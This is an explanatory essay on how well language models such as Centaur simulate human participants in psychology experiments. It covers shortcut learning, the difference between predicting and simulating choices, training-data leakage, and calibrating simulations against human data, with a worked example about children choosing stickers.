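A model can reasonably use a person's earlier choices to predict the next one. A psychologist would also use them to estimate how patient the person is, and apply that estimate to the next offer. The model is taking a shortcut if it ignores the offer and just continues the pattern of earlier choices.

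*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models when the prompt contained no psychological task, and that it did worse than those models on other tasks when the earlier choices were removed.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They removed the instructions in one condition, kept only the choices in another, and replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J in a third.

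| What Centaur received | Tasks where it beat the cognitive model | Tasks where it beat Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript without instructions | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Transcript with the false instruction | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Choices only | 2 of 4 | – |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their answers. The choices-only result is their best evidence, because that prompt contained nothing about what the participant had seen or been asked to do. However, Centaur predicted significantly better with the complete prompt than in any of the three altered conditions, so it did use some of the removed information.

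The false instruction is harder to interpret. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant does next, and the transcripts came from people who had never been told to choose J. After a few choices, the person in the prompt therefore appeared to be ignoring the instruction, and a good model should predict that they would keep ignoring it. A better test would give Centaur the instruction at the start of a new session, with no earlier choices to contradict it.

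Centaur can also predict choices without instructions by inferring the task from the rest of the transcript. If the text describes a series of shapes, choices and correct categories, the task is fairly obvious, so researchers also need to remove the details of the shapes and feedback.

Oh and Gobet (2026) ran the broadest such test so far in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 and altered the prompts of about 30 experiments. In one condition, they kept the layout and the participant's choices but replaced the specific stimuli and feedback with generic wording. For example, a prompt would still show that the participant saw something and pressed a key, but not that they saw a big black square.

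After this change, the models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned, by Oh and Gobet's measure, and their predictions became worse than chance. The loss should have been small if the layout and earlier choices were enough. Oh and Gobet also changed the order of trials in two experiments. This made no difference where the trials were independent of one another, but it did where a participant's earlier responses had determined what came next.

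These results are strong evidence against the idea that models trained on Psych-101 use only earlier choices. But the size of the loss may exaggerate how much the models normally rely on stimuli and feedback, because the generic wording was not in their training data and models can make confident mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. Liu and Ding mention the same possibility for their own altered prompts. Training a new model on the generic transcripts could separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of missing stimuli and feedback. The new model's score would show how well the layout and earlier choices alone predict people's behavior.

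The answer probably also depends on the task. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) tested Centaur on studies of how people understand computer code. Centaur's advantage over Llama came mainly from the task descriptions and the code. In most of the data sets, Llama relied more on general response habits. But for intertemporal choice, Binz and colleagues found in their own analysis that Centaur lost its advantage over the cognitive model when it was not given the earlier choices.

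### Predicting a choice and producing one

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, by Namazova and colleagues, shows why a model can predict choices well but simulate them badly. When Centaur predicts a participant's tenth choice, its prompt contains that person's first nine choices. A simulated participant has made no real choices, so the prompt contains the model's own earlier choices instead.

Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines, and the first is better until turn 50, after which the second is better. The person picks the first machine 53 times, notices the change and picks the second for the remaining 47 turns. A program that always predicts that the person will repeat their previous choice will be right 98 times out of 99. But if the program plays by itself, starting with the first machine, it will never switch.

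Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task like this, in which one option paid off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent until the odds swapped. Centaur predicted the choices in their data better than Llama did. But when it made its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end. Llama switched in a more human-like way. The comparison data came from a standard learning formula rather than from people, so the result shows that Centaur predicted choices better than it simulated them, but doesn't measure how far it was from real participants.

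The other two tasks did have human data. In the horizon task, people explore the less familiar option more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as a specialized model, but its own choices did not show this pattern. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data, participants must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur was less accurate than people and more often stuck to an old rule or lost track of the correct one.

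Binz and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion about the horizon task. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues instead measured how the share of best choices changed with the number of choices remaining. A simulation can evidently match people on an overall measure and still miss the effect an experiment was designed to find. In a waiting task, a simulated group could similarly have the right average patience but make choices that did not change with the delay.

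### Replies and later evidence

Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to these criticisms. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they had not responded by publication. Christopher Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science he thought the findings were enough "to shift the burden of proof". He said they did not refute the wider research program, because they covered only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the original prompts.

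The closest thing to a reply is a later test of Centaur on new tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. On tasks outside Centaur's training data, the additional training improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This supports their claim that Centaur generalizes, but it doesn't answer the criticism about shortcuts, because the transcripts again included people's earlier choices.

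Oh and Gobet's smaller models generalized less well. All 14 predicted held-out participants from Psych-101 better than the best model without the additional training, but only three of the models did so on 18 experiments from Psych-201. Size made little difference on the familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, but larger models were clearly better on the new ones. Success with new participants in a familiar experiment is therefore a poor guide to success with a new experiment.

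In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues also tested whether a persona improves predictions. They placed a short interview before each transcript, giving details such as the participant's age, nationality and education. This raised or lowered prediction accuracy by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The result was similar for experiments on development, where age is known to affect behavior.

That result suggests that writing "five years old" into a prompt may not produce a realistic child. However, the models could already see the participant's earlier choices, which may reveal more about a person than their age does. The study also measured predictions for individuals, and a persona might still move the average answer of a simulated group in the right direction, as it did with Janice.

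Other critics question what a good prediction would prove, even if the model used no shortcuts. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the two-step task but no training on human choices. Some of them matched people's behavior about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that matching people's behavior does not show that a model chooses the way people do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur responds implausibly to simple changes and absurd instructions, and that predicting behavior does not explain it. These objections matter most for Binz and colleagues' goal of a unified theory of the mind. A researcher who only wants to know how many people will wait for a larger reward can use a model that works differently from a person, as long as its answers remain accurate when the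 offer changes.

No published study appears to have tested Centaur in this way on choices about waiting. A researcher could give it the earlier choices of someone like the bicycle seller, with a k of 0.05, and ask it to predict whether that person would take $50 today or $60 later. The person should wait two days for the $60, but not ten. If Centaur makes the same prediction for both delays, it is probably continuing the pattern of earlier choices. The researcher could then remove those choices, let Centaur answer a series of offers by itself, and check whether its answers imply a consistent discount rate.

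## When can a simulation be trusted for an experiment nobody has run?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many six-year-olds would turn down one sticker now for four tomorrow. If nobody has offered children that choice, there is no human result to compare with a model's answer. Researchers usually argue that a model that matched people on published experiments should also match them on a new one. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, worked out when such arguments hold. They wrote mainly for economists who use language models to label large collections of text, but applied the same conditions to simulated participants.

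### Famous experiments inflate a model's score

One of Ludwig and colleagues' conditions is "no training leakage". A model's test score will overstate its accuracy on other experiments if the test experiments are more likely than those others to be in its training text and the model does better on text it has seen.

Suppose there are 100 published experiments on waiting, 20 of them famous. A model correctly predicts the direction of the result for 95 percent of the famous ones, which it has memorized, and for 60 percent of the other 80. The table shows its expected score on three sets of 20 experiments.

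| How the researcher picks 20 experiments | Famous | Not famous | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From textbooks | 16 | 4 | 88% |
| At random from the 100 | 4 | 16 | 67% |
| By designing new ones | 0 | 20 | 60% |

The textbook sample overstates the model's accuracy on new experiments by 28 percentage points. The random sample's figure of 67 percent is right for the 100 published experiments, even though the model has memorized some of them, because the sample has the same proportion of famous experiments as the full 100. But 67 percent is still too high for new experiments, because the model can't have memorized any of them.

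Ludwig and colleagues looked for leakage using short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. GPT-4o predicted whether each bill passed the House of Representatives from its description alone, and was right 91.2 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this success to leakage, but only 7.4 percent of the bills passed, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right 92.6 percent of the time. Their better evidence is that GPT-4o, when given the first half of each description and asked for the rest, reproduced it exactly for 344 bills.

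Telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after a bill's date reduced the number of exact completions only to 330. In a test with 10,000 financial headlines, exact completions rose from 60 to 73 after a similar instruction. Telling a model to forget the marshmallow test is therefore unlikely to stop it from recalling the test.

### Small errors can distort an effect

Even without leakage, a model can be wrong about the effect of age, reward or delay. Ludwig and colleagues' other condition is that the model's errors must not change the result of the researcher's analysis. In a study of age and patience, the errors must not vary with age. The table shows the share of children who wait in an invented example.

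| | Age four | Age eight | Average | Effect of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real children | 40% | 70% | 55% | 30 points |
| Model A | 30% | 80% | 55% | 50 points |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | 75% | 30 points |

Model A's average is exactly right and its estimates are never more than 10 points off, but it overstates the effect of age by two thirds. Model B's estimates are 20 points too high at both ages, so the errors cancel when the researcher subtracts one age group from the other. Model B is therefore the better choice for studying the effect of age, even though its errors are larger.

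If the researcher fits a straight line to the answers, the bias in its slope equals the slope of the errors. Model A's error rises from −10 to +10 over four years, or 5 points a year. Its simulated children therefore appear to gain 12.5 points a year, while real children gain 7.5.

High accuracy gives little protection against this problem. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labeled 90 percent of items correctly, but the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

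Personas make such errors likely because they can evoke stereotypes. Hullman and colleagues cite research in which models given a demographic identity answered more as outsiders expected the group to answer than as its members did. A stereotype of impulsive toddlers and sensible schoolchildren would exaggerate the effect of age, much as Model A does. GPT-4 may have applied such a stereotype to Janice, whose rate of waiting two hours rose from zero at age two to 100 percent at age four.

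The choice of prompt can also change the estimated effect. Ludwig and colleagues had five GPT models label headlines as good or bad news for a company, using nine prompts with each model, and then estimated how the labels related to stock returns. The estimates differed in size and in sign. A researcher who simulated children with nine personas might get nine different estimates of the effect of age, and without human data would have no good way to choose among them.

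### Checks for leakage and their blind spots

Researchers can test for recall by perturbing an experiment, but the most direct way to look for leakage without rewriting it is to use results that cannot have been in the model's training data. Ludwig and colleagues recommend testing an open model with fixed, published parameters on studies that appeared after its release. Confidential results also work if they have never been public. Closed models are less suitable because companies keep their training text secret and may update the models without notice. Ludwig and colleagues cite one study in which the same prompts to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, and another that questions the training cutoffs companies state.

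In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) also advise researchers to start with small, open models, partly so that others can repeat the work. These models may be somewhat less accurate, since the largest proprietary models have imitated people best, according to Hullman and colleagues.

A result published after a model's training cutoff may not be new to the model. The paper may have circulated for years as a draft, or its findings may repeat older ones. If psychologists ran the marshmallow test on new children tomorrow, no current model could have read the results, but many could predict them from earlier studies.

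Researchers can also ask a model directly what it remembers. When Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7 in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, it recalled no effect size accurately. But they warn that a model may benefit from having been trained on a study even if it cannot recall the effect size. The completion test on bills has the same limitation, since a model can learn from a text without memorizing it word for word.

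A third check compares accuracy across publication years. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) took 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics papers about experiments in real-world settings. For each one, GPT-4o had to choose among the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78 percent of the time. Its accuracy was highest for papers from 2024, after its training cutoff of October 2023. If memory explained the model's accuracy, it should have fallen for those papers.

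This result counts against a large role for memory, but economists often circulate working papers long before publication, so GPT-4o's training data may include drafts of the 2024 papers. Those experiments may also have been easier to predict. Testing a second model with a much earlier training cutoff would help. If it also did best on the 2024 papers, those experiments were probably easier to predict.

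Finally, researchers can check for memorization by measuring how well a model predicts a text. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) used this check in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, where models chose between a real abstract and a version with altered results. They compared how well the model could predict each passage with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict was probably memorized. The neuroscience abstracts did not show this pattern, although the Gettysburg Address did.

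Luo and colleagues also tried the measure on models whose training text is public, and the scores of passages in that text overlapped heavily with those of passages outside it. A reassuring score is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a particular scientific paper. They suggest that models store papers, which rarely appear many times in training text, as general patterns instead of exact wording. If so, the measure would not detect script knowledge at all.

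### What the large comparisons found

Several projects have compared simulated and human results across dozens of experiments. In one, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes them as coming from political science, sociology and communication. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers had filed their plans in advance, which makes the human results more trustworthy. According to Hullman and colleagues, predicted and actual effect sizes correlated at about 0.85, but the predicted effects were too large on average.

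In the review of 53 studies that Hullman and colleagues cite, Hewitt and colleagues' study was also the only one that compared models' predictions on novel scenarios with "human predictions of the same data".

Cui and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate 156 randomly selected studies in psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the models produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. The correlation between human and simulated effect sizes was about 0.5.

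The 83 percent matters more than the 81 percent for an experiment nobody has run, because the researcher doesn't know whether there is an effect to find. Suppose 100 planned experiments include 30 with a real effect and 70 without, and both rates apply to one model. The simulation would give significant results for about 24 of the 30 (81 percent) and 58 of the 70 (83 percent). About 30 percent of its positive results would be real, the same share as before the simulation. The likelihood ratio is 0.81 / 0.83, or about 1, so a significant simulated result would be no evidence of an effect in people.

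That calculation is probably too harsh. The two figures are the highest that any model reached, and they may come from different models. Some of the human studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect. But larger simulations make the problem worse. With 20,000 simulated participants in each group, a bias of one percentage point can be statistically significant. Researchers should therefore look at the size of a simulated effect and give little weight to its statistical significance.

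Results also depend on the subject of the experiment. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), Yeykelis, Pichai and their colleagues reproduced 76 percent of the main effects in a set of 133 marketing findings, but results could change with different participants, materials or measures. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management. Larger and newer models generally did better, but nearly every model failed on at least one experiment. The models failed most often on a study of how waiting time affects what customers buy. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason not to apply an average success rate to choices about waiting.

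Comparisons with published studies will also become harder to interpret as developers train models on those studies. Cui and colleagues released their materials and results, and *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model trained on 63 of the studies, with others held out for testing. Researchers can still use the held-out studies, but not the 63, to measure how well that model generalizes.

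### Drawing test scenarios at random

Researchers can estimate a model's accuracy on untested scenarios if they first define which scenarios they care about. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, did this with economic games. They started from a game in which two players each request between $11 and $20. Both receive what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets a bonus. They varied the range of requests, the size and nature of the bonus and other features, then combined the variations into 883,320 games. Almost none of these games could have been in any model's training text.

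They drew 1,500 of the games at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. To predict the choices, they used simulated players they had built months earlier by giving GPT-4o instructions based on a theory of how many steps ahead people think. On average, these players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without the instructions, and 1.38 and 1.48 times as much as two standard methods from game theory.

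Because the draw was random, the confidence intervals for these comparisons apply to all 883,320 games. If a few games had leaked into GPT-4o's training data, the sample would contain them in about the same proportion as the full set, so they would not bias the estimate. The guarantee covers only the average over this family of games. With about three people per game, Manning and Horton could not judge individual games accurately.

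They also show why a researcher should choose a prompt using one kind of scenario and test it on another. If people who divide $20 give away between $6 and $9, a model told to offer a random amount in that range will match them perfectly, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. Telling the model to be "self-interested but fair" could work for both amounts. In their tests, prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched people in one version of a game but failed in others. A child persona told to "wait 60 percent of the time" would have the same weakness.

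### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Random sampling can show how wrong a model is. Calibration uses the same human answers to correct the errors. The researcher simulates every scenario, tests a random sample of them on people, and adjusts the simulated average by the difference between people and the model in that sample:

corrected average = simulated average in all scenarios + (human average in the sample − simulated average in the sample)

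If the model overstates people's patience by 12 points in the sample, for example, the researcher subtracts 12 points from its overall average. This correction works even if the model is biased, as long as the sample represents all the scenarios and the model was not trained on the human answers. Some versions give the simulation less weight when it predicts poorly, so a bad model does little harm.

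Ludwig and colleagues tested calibration on the bills, which trained readers had already sorted by policy topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and used the readers' labels for only 250 of them to correct a model's labels. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and always more precise on average than estimates from those 250 labels alone. Results were similar with 125 of the readers' labels.

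The gains have been smaller for human behavior, which is harder to predict than the topic of a bill. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, so the 100,000 simulated decisions were equivalent to at most 1,275 human ones. In another study, which used 100 human responses to two large surveys, the gain was at most 14 percent. People often answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how well any model can predict their answers.

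Hullman and colleagues also point out that a researcher needs enough human data to estimate the model's bias reliably, and that those data may already be enough to answer the question. Calibration is therefore most useful when each human answer is expensive to collect, as in studies of small children.

### A worked study of children and stickers

A researcher could use both remedies to study how children choose between one sticker now and more stickers later. The scenarios could vary the later reward (2, 3, 4, 6 or 10 stickers), the delay (1, 2, 5, 10, 15 or 30 minutes, one hour or one day) and the child's age (4, 5, 6, 7 or 8), which gives 200 combinations. The researcher settles on a model and a prompt and collects 200 simulated answers to each scenario, or 40,000 in total.

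The researcher then draws eight scenarios at random for each age and offers each one to 15 children of that age. Each child makes one choice, so this requires 600 children. The table shows invented results for these 40 scenarios.

| Age | Children who choose to wait | Simulated children who choose to wait | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 40% | +2 |
| 5 | 48% | 55% | +7 |
| 6 | 57% | 69% | +12 |
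| 7 | 65% | 82% | +17 |
| 8 | 72% | 94% | +22 |
| Average | 56% | 68% | +12 |

In the 40 scenarios tested with children, the model overestimates their patience by 12 points on average. If this error varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is 20 / √40 = 3.2 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. Because the researcher drew the 40 scenarios at random, this interval applies to the average error across all 200, including the 160 that no child has faced.

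The model's error in a single scenario will often be larger. The average squared difference between the model and the children is about 12² + 20² = 544, which corresponds to a typical difference of 23 points. Some of that difference is due to chance, because each scenario was tested on a sample of 15 children. If about 44 percent of children would take the sticker now, chance adds roughly 150 to the squared difference, allowing for some variation between scenarios. Subtracting 150 leaves 394, or a typical error of about 20 points. If 70 percent of simulated children wait in an untested scenario, the true figure could easily be 50 percent.

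The researcher can correct the overall average much more reliably. If an average of 66 percent of the simulated children wait across the 200 scenarios, the corrected figure is 66 − 12 = 54 percent, give or take 6 points.

The effect of age needs its own correction, because the model's error grows by 5 points with each year of age. If the share of simulated children who wait rises by 13 points a year across all 200 scenarios, the corrected increase is 8 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 12. The uncorrected 13 falls outside that interval, so a researcher who relied on the simulation alone would overstate the effect of age.

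With the same 600 children, the researcher could instead test 100 scenarios on six children each. Because the model's error varies so much between scenarios, this would narrow the margin of error on its average from about 6 points to 5. But six children are too few to show whether the model is wrong about any particular scenario. Asking each child several questions would save money, but one child's answers tend to be similar, so ten answers from one child give less information than one answer from each of ten children.

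The researcher must choose the prompt before seeing the children's answers to the 40 scenarios. If the researcher tried ten personas and kept the one that best fitted those answers, the measured error would be too small. The researcher can use existing data to help choose the prompt. For example, the waiting times that Yanaoka and colleagues published for children in Japan and the United States could rule out a persona that makes every child patient.

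The results apply only to what the researcher sampled. They don't show how accurate the model would be for three-year-olds, for a wait of a week, for marshmallows or for children in another country. They also apply to one version of one model with one prompt, which is another reason to use a model that its developer cannot change.

Before using the model for the remaining 160 scenarios, the researcher should compare it with something simpler. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) measure a language model's value by how many human observations an ordinary statistical method would need to predict as well. Using a long-running survey of American households, they found that a model's predictions were worth about 20 observations for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. These results don't show how many observations a model's knowledge about children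 and stickers would be worth.

In the sticker study, the obvious alternative to the language model is the hyperbolic formula, with a typical discount rate k for each age and some variation among children. The researcher could fit the formula to the children's choices in 30 of the 40 scenarios, predict the other ten, and repeat this with different groups of ten. For a fair comparison, the researcher should use the same 30 scenarios to correct the language model's errors by age. With the invented numbers above, the corrected model's predictions would still be off by about 14 points in a typical scenario. If the formula's predictions were off by 10, the researcher should use the formula.
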